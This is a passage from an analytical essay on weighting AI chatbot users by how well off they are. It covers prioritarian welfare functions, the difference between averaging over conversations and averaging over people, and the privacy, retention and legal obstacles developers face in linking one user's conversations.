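# Identity, privacy and observability obstacles to weighting AI users by their welfare

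## What does it take to give worse-off users more weight?

Welfare weighting means adjusting how much a benefit counts according to how well off its recipient is. Economists use versions of it to assess taxes and climate policy. For an AI system such as a chatbot, it would mean that an improvement for users whose lives are going badly counts for more than an equal improvement for users whose lives are going well.

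Suppose a developer has records of a million interactions, each a single conversation between a user and the system. Each record includes an interaction score, which measures how well the conversation served the user and might be a star rating or a classifier's estimate. The developer must choose between update A, which brings a modest improvement to people who are badly off, and update B, which brings a larger one to people who are comfortable. If it averages the scores, it will choose B. But the developer wants to give more weight to improvements for badly-off users, so it needs a rule for combining benefits to different people into one verdict, and facts about those people that the scores do not contain.

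### The priority view and the concave transform

Economists call such a rule a social welfare function, a formula that takes the welfare of each person in an outcome and returns a single number for the whole outcome. The simplest is the utilitarian one, which adds up everyone's welfare. If w₁ is the welfare of the first person and there are N people, the outcome scores w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the prioritarian score as g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N), where g is a concave transform, a function that always rises but ever more slowly.

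The square root is an easy example. Raising a person's welfare from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the total, because √1 is 1 and √2 is about 1.41. Raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 0.17, so the first one-unit gain counts about 2.4 times as much as the second. This extra weight is the priority weight. Suppose update A takes one person from 1 to 2, while update B takes another from 8 to 10. Plain addition ranks B higher because it adds two units and A adds one. Adding square roots ranks A higher, because A adds 0.41 and B adds 0.33.

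The best-known statement of the moral idea is in Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the text of a 1991 lecture: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Parfit adapted a case from Thomas Nagel in which a parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit set the healthy child's welfare at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 and 9. Total welfare is higher in the suburb, at 34 against 30. A prioritarian may still choose the city, because the disabled child is worse off and so that child's smaller gain counts for more.

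Parfit offered no formula for how much priority to give worse-off people and left it to judgement. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a paper on how generative AI tools and their users communicate, uses a standard family of functions in which one parameter, γ, sets the degree of priority. The function raises each user's utility to the power 1 − γ, adds up the results and divides by 1 − γ. At γ = 0 the function is utilitarian, and as γ grows without limit only the worst-off user counts. The results for Nagel's case at four values of γ are below.

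| Transform | γ | Weight of a gain from 1 to 2, relative to a gain from 8 to 9 | Better choice in Nagel's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain addition) | 0 | 1 | Suburb |
| Square root | ½ | 2.4 | Suburb |
| Logarithm | 1 | 5.9 | Suburb |
| −1/w | 2 | 36 | City |

A developer who picks the square root because it is familiar therefore gets a fairly weak form of priority that still favors the healthy child.

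The numbers in the formula must also measure benefits, not money or any other resource, because Parfit required each extra unit to be a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it. The same sum of money usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, but simply adding up benefits already accounts for that. Priority gives the worse-off person's benefits extra weight beyond this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the numbers must be comparable between people, in both levels and differences. A star rating meets neither condition as it stands, because nobody knows whether the step from two stars to three is worth as much as the step from four to five, or whether one user's three stars equal another's.

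Prioritarianism requires less information than its rivals in one respect. Parfit compared the worse off to people at high altitude, who struggle to breathe because of where they are and not because others are lower down. A person's weight depends on their absolute level of welfare, so the developer can compare two updates by looking only at the people the choice affects. A rule that weights people by rank, with the most weight for the worst-off person and the next most for the second worst-off, would require the developer to know where each affected user stands among all the others.

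Some philosophers deny that a benefit to a worse-off person adds more value than an equal benefit to anyone else. Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, argues for this view from three premises: an outcome that is better for every individual is better; an outcome with higher average utility, higher total utility and no more inequality is better; and "better than" is transitive. A developer who accepts his argument can add up users' welfare without priority weights.

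### Lives, times and single conversations

Prioritarians disagree about whether to judge who is worse off by people's whole lives or by their present condition. Parfit listed both possibilities, along with priority for the most urgent needs, and then set the question aside. Adler writes in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025) that theorists of distributive justice usually choose whole lives.

One of Adler's examples shows the difference. Mia has a welfare of 10 in each of two periods, and Jude has 20 in each. In a second world they trade places in the second period, so Mia gets 10 and then 20 while Jude gets 20 and then 10. Their lifetime totals change from 20 and 40 to 30 each, and the sum of the square roots of those totals rises from 10.80 to 10.95. Applying the square root to each period separately gives the same sum in both worlds, because each has two tens and two twenties.

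Adler defends applying priority to whole lives on the ground that persons are separate. If Keith gives something up today, the benefit might go to Keith next year or to Jarrell now. Priority by moments treats the two transfers alike whenever the recipients' momentary levels match, although Keith is compensated only in the first. Andrić and Herlitz object in *Prioritarianism, timeslices, and prudential value* that priority by moments can also count delayed gratification as a change for the worse. Suppose a person at welfare level 4 now and 9 later gives up 3 now to gain 4 later. Her total rises from 13 to 14, but the sum of the square roots of her levels falls from 5 to about 4.6.

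Segall, a political theorist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that priority should go to those who are worse off at a given time, and that only equality concerns complete lives. Kappel's *Equality, Priority, and Time* (1997) discusses the objection to whole-life views of equality that two people whose lives are equally good overall may still differ greatly, at any time, in how well off they are.

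Few participants in this debate were thinking about anything as small as a chatbot conversation. Even at a single moment, a person's welfare includes everything about how they are faring, such as their health, money, company and pain, whereas an interaction score covers only one task. A wealthy lawyer with a good life has a low score after getting a useless answer about a restaurant, while a man facing eviction may give five stars to a well-drafted letter. Accepting Segall's view would therefore not justify the developer in treating low scores as low welfare.

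Adler argues that some goods, such as achieving a goal, take time, and that nobody can say how much a single moment of working towards a goal is worth without knowing what came of it. This argument applies even more strongly to conversations. For example, the value to a student of a conversation about the third chapter of her thesis depends partly on whether she finishes the thesis.

### Linking, standing and permission

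To carry out its plan in full, the developer has to meet three requirements.

A system that gives worse-off users more weight must be able to tell when two interactions come from the same person. Three hundred low scores may come from three hundred people who each had one bad evening, or from one person whom the system fails every day. To follow the priority view, the system must apply the square root to each person's welfare and average over people, rather than apply it to each score and average over conversations.

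The developer must also know how well off each person is overall, at present or over a whole life. Linking a user's conversations does not supply this, because even a complete history may show what the user asked and how satisfied they were but nothing reliable about their income or health. The developer can ask users, obtain records from elsewhere, or fall back on a proxy such as country or language.

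Finally, it needs permission to use both kinds of knowledge for this purpose. Permission depends on the law, what the developer told users when it collected the data, and whether the use is fair to them.

A developer can fall short on any of these for different reasons, and the reason matters. If it has destroyed the codes that connected conversations to accounts, it may no longer be able to link them. If it has the codes but a statute or its own privacy policy bars this use, it is not allowed to link them. Often neither is true, and the developer has never asked its users how they are doing, a choice it could change at any time.

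The first two requirements can also partly substitute for each other. One conversation rarely changes a person's life much, so for most purposes the developer can treat their priority weight as fixed at the slope of the transform at their current welfare. For the square root, that slope is 1/(2√w), so a user at a welfare of 1 gets a weight of 0.5 and a user at 9 gets 0.17, a ratio of three to one. If a record already includes a trustworthy measure of how well off its user is, the developer can weight it without knowing which other records belong to the same user. In practice, though, attaching that measure usually requires identifying the person at some point.

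### Where the weight enters

The requirements also depend on where the developer applies the weight, which can be in evaluating a system, in the training objective, or in responding to an individual user.

Giving worse-off users more weight is least demanding in evaluation. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, write social welfare as an average of w(x) · u(x), where u(x) is the utility of person x and w(x) is a weight the planner chooses. They point out that an ordinary accuracy figure is already a welfare function of this form, with every weight equal to one. A developer that reports an unweighted average is therefore still taking a position on how much each person counts.

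To replace those weights with priority weights, the developer needs to know how well off a sample of people is, not its whole user base. It could recruit a few thousand volunteers, ask about their circumstances with their consent, let them use both updates and compare the weighted averages. Linking each volunteer's circumstances to their results is easy in such a panel. Other users stay unidentified, and the result affects them only through the choice of update, which is the same for everyone.

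In the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers and the model is trained towards the answers they prefer. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) traces the usual justification for this method to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if individuals and society both rank gambles by the axioms of expected utility, if society treats people symmetrically, and if society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities, which gives no extra weight to the worse off.

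Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how a developer could apply welfare weights. They represent person n's preferences as a list of numbers, θₙ, with one number for each feature of an answer that people might care about. The developer multiplies each person's list by a welfare weight wₙ, adds the lists together and optimizes the model for the result. Standard practice pools everyone's comparisons of answers anonymously, so there is no θₙ to multiply. To apply the weights, the developer has to collect preferences by individual, or at least by group.

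Even then, the weights have to come from outside the feedback. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure a person's welfare by how much better the model's choices are for that person than random choices, so their "worst-off" agent is the one the model serves worst, who may be rich. Annotators also may not be users, so giving extra weight to a poor annotator's preferences helps poor users only to the extent that they want the same things from the system as the annotator does.

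A developer can give badly-off people as a class more weight in training or evaluation without needing to know who each user is when the system answers. Two users who send the same prompt use the same model, whatever their circumstances.

Weighting the response is different because the system needs information about particular people while it is answering them. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind built something close to this in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They asked small groups of people in the UK to write down their opinions on political questions. A language model generated 16 candidate consensus statements, and a second model predicted how much each participant would agree with each one. A social welfare function with an adjustable aversion to inequality then combined the predictions to pick the winner. The method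 needs every participant's own opinion, and it assumes that one person's agreement is comparable with another's. The function protects whoever in the group disagrees most, rather than the poorest or the sickest. In a separate test, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in average or minimum agreement between the welfare functions, so changing the formula may do little when the candidates are much alike.

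Most conversations with a chatbot involve only one user. If an answer affects only that user, multiplying the value of each possible answer by the same priority weight doesn't change which answer is best. Gambles are an exception, because a concave transform favours the safer option. The weight matters when users compete for something scarce, such as computing time, a place in a queue or the attention of a human adviser. The developer then has to know that a particular user is badly off and treat her differently because of it.

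## How does weighting interactions differ from weighting people?

A developer comparing two versions of its system usually starts from a log of interaction scores. The easiest way to give more weight to improvements in low scores is to apply a concave transform, such as the square root, to every score and average the results. This method, called interaction-level weighting, resembles the prioritarian formula, but that formula takes one number for each person, and the log has one for each conversation.

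### The two formulas

Suppose N people have M interactions between them. Person i has nᵢ of these interactions, sᵢⱼ is the score of that person's j-th interaction, and aᵢ is the average of that person's scores. The two values are:

- interaction-level value = (1/M) · Σ g(sᵢⱼ), summing over all M interactions
- person-level value = (1/N) · Σ g(aᵢ), summing over all N people

Interaction-level weighting counts a person once for every conversation, while person-level weighting counts everyone once. Interaction-level weighting also transforms each score before any averaging, whereas person-level weighting averages each person's scores and then transforms the result.

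A halfway formula separates these two differences. It applies g to every score, averages the results within each person, and then averages over people. Moving from interaction-level weighting to this formula removes the effect of volume, and moving from this formula to person-level weighting changes only where g is applied.

### Heavy users count more

Let g be the square root, and suppose there are ten users. One has 91 interactions, all scoring 9. The other nine have one interaction each, scoring 1. The interaction-level value is (91 × 3 + 9 × 1)/100, or 2.82. The person-level value is (3 + 9 × 1)/10, or 1.2. Each user's scores are constant, so the halfway formula also gives 1.2, and the whole gap comes from differences in how many interactions each user has. The developer would see the same 2.82 if every interaction scored about 8, although nine of the ten users here had a score of 1.

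The number of conversations can also outweigh the priority the developer meant to give. With the square root, person-level weighting gives a small gain for a light user three times the weight of the same gain for the heavy user. Interaction-level weighting counts the heavy user's gain 91 times, once per conversation, so that gain gets about 30 times the weight of the light user's. In an average over interactions, person i carries an extra weight of nᵢ/M, which nobody chose on ethical grounds.

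A stronger transform reduces the problem. In the family of functions with parameter γ, the light user's priority weight is 9^γ times the heavy user's. At γ = 2 the ratio is 81, which is less than 91, so the light user outweighs the heavy user only when γ exceeds about 2.05. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a paper on whose preferences a developer should collect, proves more generally that if a single option is best for whoever is worst off, strong enough priority will select that option whatever fixed positive weights people carry. Conversation counts are weights of this kind as long as each user's scores do not vary and the counts are the same under every option. The counts may differ between options, because an update that people like can bring them back more often.

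Whether the volume effect hurts badly served users depends on who the heavy users are. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Most users were active on few days, and a small number on very many. In eight of nine kinds of task, users active on 26 days or more completed a larger share of their tasks than users active on ten days or fewer. The gap was 19.3 percentage points for summarization, 7.5 for information gathering and 3.6 for simple lookups. In website navigation, the less active users completed more. The active users had done better from their first conversations, so practice does not explain much of the difference. Averaging over the interactions in such a log would give more weight to people the system already served well.

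That evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. A language model judged whether each task was complete, and two human annotators who checked a sample agreed with each other on only 62% of it. Many conversations that the model labelled incomplete, such as those where a user just typed "Hi", had no definite task, so Hicke and Tomlinson treat completion as a sign of how concrete the task was. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the completion rate rose with the number of days a user was active, but only up to about five days.

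Researchers already have ways to count every user equally. Hicke and Tomlinson averaged over each user's conversations in a day, then over that user's active days, then over users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) computed the mix of topics for each participant before averaging across participants. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues drew one sample in proportion to message volume and another with up to six messages per user. None of these averages includes a concave transform, but adding one inside the per-user average would give the halfway formula.

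### Where the transform goes

The second difference appears even when everyone has the same number of conversations. Suppose two users have two interactions each, and the developer is choosing between two versions of its system, policy P and policy Q. Policy P yields scores of 1, 1, 9 and 9, while policy Q yields 4.5 every time. Interaction-level weighting that averages the square roots of these scores gives P a value of 2.00 and Q 2.12.

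The person-level value of Q is also 2.12, because both users average 4.5. The person-level value of P depends on who got which scores. If one user got both 1s, the users' averages are 1 and 9, and P is worth (1 + 3)/2, or 2.00. If each user got a 1 and a 9, both average 5, and P is worth √5, or 2.24. Q is better than P in the first case and worse in the second.

An unlinked log has the same four numbers in both cases. It does not show which conversations came from the same user, so no statistical method can determine the right ranking from it. Interaction-level weighting always ranks Q first. Its value for P matches the person-level value only when one user got both 1s, so a developer that relies on it in effect assumes that the same people always have the bad conversations.

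The loss from that assumption grows as the transform gets stronger. One way to see this is to find the uniform score that would be worth as much as policy P if both users received it every time.

| Transform | If one user got both 1s | If each user got a 1 and a 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 5 | 5 |
| Square root | 4 | 5 |
| Logarithm | 3 | 5 |
| −1/w | 1.8 | 5 |

Without a transform, P beats Q's 4.5 in either case, so the developer doesn't need to link any conversations. With the square root, P's worth changes by one point depending on which conversations belong together, and with −1/w it changes by more than three. A developer that cares more about the worst off therefore has more reason to find this out.

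Economists who measure poverty over several years face the same choice, with years in place of conversations. *Intertemporal Poverty Measurement* (Porter and Quinn, 2008) describes two measures from *Is transient poverty different?* (Jalan and Ravallion, 2000), a study of households in rural China. Both use the squared poverty gap, which is (1 − x/z)² for an income x below the poverty line z and zero otherwise. The "total" measure averages this squared gap over all households and years. The "chronic" measure first averages each household's income over the years, then uses that average to calculate one squared gap for the household.

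With a poverty line of 10, a household with an income of 1 in one year and 9 in the next has squared proportional gaps of 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. At its mean income of 5, the squared gap is 0.25. Jalan and Ravallion attribute the remaining 0.16 to fluctuations in the household's consumption and call it transient poverty. Because the squared gap measures how bad things are, transforming before averaging gives the higher number here, whereas with welfare and a concave transform it gives the lower one. Otherwise the 0.16 corresponds to the difference between 2.00 and 2.24 for policy P. Economists can calculate transient poverty only if they survey the same households every year. If they surveyed a fresh sample each year, they would be in the same position as a developer with an unlinked log, able to calculate the total but not to divide it.

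*Measurement of chronic and transient poverty*, a study with an application to Pakistan, adds that the relative sizes of chronic and transient poverty depend on the poverty measure the analyst picks. The table above shows the same dependence for conversations.

### What the log can still settle

Even when the person-level value cannot be calculated from the log, the log can sometimes give limits on it through Jensen's inequality. For a concave function, applying the function to an average gives a result at least as large as applying it to each value and then averaging. The square root is concave, for example. The average of 1 and 9 is 5, and √5 is about 2.24, while the average of √1 and √9 is 2.

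Suppose everyone has the same number of interactions. Applied to the scores of one person, Jensen's inequality shows that g(aᵢ) is at least as large as the average of that person's g(sᵢⱼ). Averaging both sides over people turns the right-hand side into the interaction-level value, which is therefore a lower limit. Applied a second time, now across people, the inequality shows that the average of g(aᵢ) is at most g of the average of the aᵢ. With equal numbers of interactions, the average of the aᵢ is simply the mean of all the scores. Putting the two together:

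mean of g(score) ≤ person-level value ≤ g(mean score)

For policy P the limits are 2.00 and 2.24, and each is the true value in one of the two cases. For policy Q both limits are 2.12. The developer cannot rank P and Q because Q falls inside P's range. If Q yielded 5.5 every time, it would be worth 2.35 and would beat P whoever got the 1s. If it yielded 3.5 every time, it would be worth 1.87 and would lose in both cases. The ranking depends on linking only when Q's uniform score lies between 4 and 5.

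These limits fail when people have different numbers of interactions and the developer does not know how many each person had. In the example with 91 conversations, the mean of the square roots is 2.82 and the square root of the mean score is 2.88, but the true person-level value is 1.2, far below both. If the 91 nines had instead come from 91 different people and all nine 1s from a single person, the same hundred scores would give a person-level value of 2.98, above both.

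The developer can correct the limits without full linking if every record includes nᵢ, its user's number of interactions. Each record is then weighted by 1/nᵢ, so the heavy user's 91 records count as one person. The lower limit becomes the halfway formula, and the upper limit becomes g of the reweighted mean score. In the example, these are 1.2 and √1.8, or about 1.34. A count on each record reveals much less than a list of which records belong together, though the developer must have linked the records at some stage to count them.

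*Who Should We Listen to More?* uses Jensen's inequality for a different guarantee. Its welfare function takes each person's utility, between 0 and 1, adds a small constant, raises the result to a negative power ρ, divides by ρ and averages over people. Maximizing this function also maximizes a lower bound on the average utility of the worst-off fraction of people, whatever the size of that fraction. If the developer averages over conversations instead of people, the guarantee protects the worst tenth of conversations but may not protect the worst-served tenth of users.

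### Average, total or worst episode

The person-level formula so far treats a person's welfare from the system as the average of their scores. Poverty economists have argued about the same assumption for income. Porter and Quinn note that averaging treats wellbeing in one period as a perfect substitute for wellbeing in another. Calvo and Dercon (2007), in *Chronic Poverty and All That*, test this with two imagined histories in which the bad years are equally bad but the good years are better in one. Averaging implies that the person with better good years was less poor over the period, but someone who thinks that plenty in one year cannot make up for hunger in another would disagree. When Calvo and Dercon applied several measures to data from Ethiopia, the conclusions about poverty depended on whether the measure let good years compensate for bad ones.

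When little is at stake, a chatbot user's good interactions can plausibly make up for bad ones, as two good recipes probably make up for a bad one. A wrong answer about the deadline for an appeal is too serious for a good recipe to offset.

A user's scores can be totalled instead of averaged. If each conversation brings a separate benefit, a user with ten useful conversations has gained more than a user with one, and averaging their scores obscures this difference. Suppose one user has a single conversation scoring 9 and another has ten scoring 1 each. The second user is much worse off by averages, at 1 against 9, but slightly better off by totals, at 10 against 9. For a developer who gives no priority to worse-off users, linking conversations to users makes no difference to the overall total, because the sum of all users' totals is the sum of all the scores. Linking does make a difference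 if the developer applies a concave transform to each user's total.

Totals make sense only on a scale where zero means the conversation left the user no better or worse off than not having it. Star ratings have no such zero, so on a five-star scale, a user who gives one star six times has a higher total than a user who gives five stars once. Totals also make light users look badly off, though many may just have little need for the system.

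Another alternative is to judge each person's service by its worst episode. If one user got both 1s under policy P, the users' worst scores are 1 and 9, and P is worth 2.00. If each user got a 1, P is worth only 1.00. Spreading the bad conversations over both users therefore lowers the value under this rule, whereas it raised the value under averaging. Policy Q, at 2.12, is higher in both cases, so a developer that judges by worst episodes can rank these two policies without linking conversations to users. When users have equal numbers of interactions, the interaction-level value is an upper limit under this rule, because a user's worst score is never higher than their other scores. However, a person with 91 conversations will tend to look worse served than a person with one, because they have had many more chances of a terrible conversation.

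Calvo and Dercon also consider transforming each period's value before adding the values up, so that good periods only partly make up for bad ones. Interaction-level weighting does this when everyone has the same number of interactions. A developer could therefore adopt it as a moral view about users, not only as a stopgap. The developer would then have to hold that scores of 1 and 9 for the same person are as bad as a 1 for one person and a 9 for another. This view is priority by moments applied to conversations, and it faces Adler's objection that the person who loses also gains only in the first case.

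Frequency and order may also matter. The handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes a "spells" method that counts people as chronically poor if their income is often below the poverty line, say in two periods out of four. The chatbot equivalent would identify users for whom at least half of all conversations fail. Calvo and Dercon ask whether three bad years in a row are worse than three separate ones. It is similarly unclear whether five failed conversations about one urgent problem are worse for a user than five failures months apart. No average, total or worst score captures that difference, and an unlinked log does not record it.

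### Harms that matter as single events

The case for weighting interactions is strongest when a single conversation can do serious harm. If the system gives someone a dangerous answer about mixing medicines, it matters little how many good answers that person had before, or whether the next dangerous answer goes to the same person or to someone else. The developer should want to know how often the system gives such answers.

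Person-level weighting handles such harms badly because it can give equally dangerous failures very different weights. If a person's only conversation scores 1 when it should have scored 9, the square root of their average score falls from 3 to 1. If the person has 90 other conversations that scored 9, the same failure lowers their average only to 8.91 and its square root to 2.985. The failure counts about 136 times as much in the first case, although it may have been just as dangerous in the second. Interaction-level weighting gives it the same weight in both cases.

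OpenAI evaluates some of its models' behavior in roughly this way. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, in which automated graders found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. The score is a rate over responses, so calculating it doesn't require knowing which responses went to the same person.

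The same post gives estimates of how common distress is, counted both by users and by messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear for about 0.07% of users active in a given week but in only 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the shares are 0.15% and 0.03%. Presumably a user enters the weekly count on the strength of a few messages, while the rest of what that user writes is ordinary. A developer that looked only at the share of messages would underestimate how many people are affected. (The post's two figures on suicide do not allow this comparison, because the one for messages includes implicit signs and the one for users does not.)

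Some dangers also can't be seen in any single event. In another post, OpenAI describes risk that "only becomes clear over time", with signals spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversations. A developer that scores each conversation separately will miss a user whose state worsens a little every week.

The argument from single events supports only counting grave failures one by one and penalizing them heavily. It doesn't justify interaction-level weighting, which takes the square root of every score in the log and so gives extra weight to a useless restaurant recommendation as well as to the dangerous medical answer. A developer could count grave failures separately and use person-level weighting for everything else.

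### Welfare from the system is a small part of a life

A developer that links every conversation to the right person and combines each person's scores defensibly still learns only how much good the system does each user.

If the wealthy lawyer's conversations always score 1 and those of the man facing eviction always score 9, person-level weighting with the square root gives a small gain for the lawyer three times the weight of an equal gain for the other man. But if the rest of the lawyer's life is worth 99 on the same scale and the rest of the other man's life is worth 7, their overall standings are 100 and 16. The slopes of the square root at those points are 0.05 and 0.125, so the man facing eviction should get two and a half times the lawyer's weight. Linking each person's conversations provides the scores of 1 and 9, but not the values for the rest of their lives.

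## Why can developers often not link one person's interactions?

A company that runs a chatbot has to know which account sent each message so that it can bill customers, show people their earlier chats and stop abuse. But the staff who evaluate and train the model, and who would calculate a person-level value, often work from a copy of the logs without account codes. They may therefore be unable to link a user's conversations, even though the company can do so for other purposes.

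### What the running service holds

Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats stay in a user's account until the user deletes them or a workplace's retention policy removes them. Chatterji and colleagues studied ChatGPT's growth using an OpenAI table that lists each consumer user's daily message count, country, subscription plan, date of first use and age band. A developer with such counts can already stop heavy users from dominating an average.

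Staff who enforce the rules look at accounts more closely than researchers do. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for studying logs at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot. A model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model titles each cluster. Analysts who use the research version see only the clusters. In the safety version, a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic used the tool to find a large group of accounts all requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

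Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that its research runs of Clio never analyze any specific individual's behavior. The safety runs show that Anthropic has the technical means to link a user's conversations, so it is policy that keeps the research runs from doing so.

### What users can delete or keep out

When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. It may keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already de-identified the chat and disassociated it from the account. A developer could include a disassociated chat in an average over interactions, but not in an average over people, because it no longer has a record of whose chat it was.

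Some chats never enter the history. According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, temporary chats create no memories and OpenAI does not use them to improve its models, although it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat, subject to the user's model-improvement setting.

That setting lets consumers stop OpenAI from using their chats to improve its models. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. It is less clear whether opting out of model improvement also opts a user out of welfare measurement. A developer that compares two updates to decide which one to release is improving its product in the ordinary sense, so a user who had opted out could reasonably object to the developer using her chats for this.

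Deletion can also distort a user's average score. If someone has one chat that scores 1 and another that scores 9, deleting the bad one raises their average from 5 to 9. People who delete their most frustrating chats will look better served than they were, and the developer cannot measure this bias from chats it no longer has.

### People who use the model through another company's product

Many people use a model without having an account with its developer. They use a product that another firm has built on the model, and that firm sends their messages to the developer through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. The developer then records the messages under the firm's account. A million people may use the model through that account, and the developer cannot reliably tell them apart unless the firm attaches a code for each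 user.

The firm can usually link the conversations, because its customers log in to its product. WildChat, a public collection of conversations, came from a chatbot that a third party ran using OpenAI's API. The third party, not OpenAI, asked users to agree to have their conversations published.

Published studies of how people use chatbots mostly leave out business traffic. Chatterji and colleagues excluded ChatGPT's business, enterprise and education plans, and Tamkin and colleagues reported no results from API customers or business plans. Some organizations also have "Zero Retention" agreements with Anthropic, which keep their accounts out of these analyses.

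### A sample organized by user

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues, used the developer's own consumer logs. Most of its results on topics are based on one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations. This sample works well for estimating how much of ChatGPT's use is homework or cooking, but it is little help in tracking how one person fares over time.

The study drew its volume-weighted sample and its sample of up to six messages per user from the same group of about 130,000 users. The volume-weighted sample has 1.58 million messages, an average of about 12 per user. OpenAI had to know which messages came from the same user to cap the other sample at six per user, so user-level sampling is feasible even for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

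Nobody on the research team read the messages. Software removed personal details, and language models then sorted the messages into categories. One model rated the quality of the interaction. OpenAI therefore had both an interaction score and a way to group messages by user, which a person-level average requires.

Linking six of a user's messages gives most of the benefit of linking them all. Suppose a user's messages score 1 half the time and 9 the other half, and the transform is the square root. The user's true average is 5, and its square root is about 2.24. A developer that samples one message from each such user will get a square root of 1 or 3, which averages 2.00 over many users. If it samples six messages at random from each user and takes the square root of their mean, it will get about 2.20 on average. This is still slightly low because the mean of six messages varies by chance,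 and that variation lowers the average of a concave transform.

The samples have large gaps, however. Chatterji and colleagues left out:

- users who had opted out of sharing their messages for model training
- users who gave their age as under 18
- conversations that users had deleted
- banned and deactivated accounts
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in

Logged-out users were a minority over the study period. Their messages were available only from March 2025, so the study dropped them all for consistency. It also excluded deleted chats, many of which OpenAI no longer has, and users who opted out of training, whose chats OpenAI presumably still has. The study trained no model on those users' chats, so excluding them looks like caution by OpenAI rather than a strict requirement of the opt-out setting.

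A developer that wants to give worse-off people more weight mainly needs to know whether the people missing from a sample are worse off than those in it. Chatterji and colleagues did not set out to answer this question and could not have answered it with their samples. A developer that evaluates updates on a similar sample would give no weight to a fifteen-year-old who reports her age honestly.

The study also connected usage to education and occupation, which are closer to overall standing than any interaction score. A vendor compiled this information from public sources for about 130,000 users and held it in a data clean room, where two organizations can run agreed calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. A committee of six coauthors and the data partner both had to approve every query that touched the job data. The partner allowed results only for groups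 of at least 100 users. If 99 users were anesthesiologists, the output would place them in a broader group, such as medical professionals, or suppress their results. The vendor deleted its data at the end of the study.

A clean room of this kind could support a welfare-weighted evaluation. The two parties could assign each user a weight inside the room, calculate the weighted average for each of two updates, and take out only those two averages. The developer would never learn any user's occupation, but it would still need the partner's approval and a defensible way to turn an occupation into a weight.

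### Fresh samples and minimum group sizes

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each.

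Under the privacy rules in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the tool drops any cluster below a minimum number of conversations or accounts, and each study gets its own random sample. Anthropic argues that fresh samples make it hard to identify people by combining studies. It would revisit this reasoning if it ran several studies on one sample or supported longitudinal research, which follows the same people over time. A person-level evaluation would usually need longitudinal research.

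Drawing a fresh random sample of conversations for each study also makes linking nearly useless, even for a developer that has all the account codes. If 1,000 users have 50 conversations each and a study samples one conversation in every thousand, about 49 users will appear in the sample, and only about one will appear twice. The developer could read the same number of conversations by picking one user in every thousand and reading all 50 of that user's conversations, and it would then know that user's average.

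Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations in two ways, and neither weights users equally. One method gives longer conversations more weight, and the other gives every conversation the same weight. With both, someone who starts 50 conversations is far more likely to appear in the sample than someone who starts one.

Minimum group sizes can also hide badly served users from a developer that cares about the worst off. If the system fails speakers of a rare language and only a few of them are in the sample, the tool will drop their cluster and analysts will not see the failure. Privacy testing may lead to stricter minimums. Anthropic gave its results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and could not, though they connected one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users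 per cluster substantially, which will also hide more small groups of badly served users.

Cost is not much of a barrier. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Anthropic also keeps track of accounts in some of its research. For a study of its coding tool, it counted about 235,000 people behind about 400,000 sessions. When people agree to interviews, it may also combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude.

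### Can a linked record be anonymous?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. A developer that could link one person's interactions while keeping the data anonymous would avoid most of the legal difficulties.

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the guidelines, information is personal if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. In one of the EDPB's examples, an advertising company receives no names or email addresses but follows each visitor across websites using a code derived from their device. The visitors are identifiable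 to the company because it can choose which advertisements each of them sees. By the same reasoning, an account code identifies a user to a developer that can use it to single out that account.

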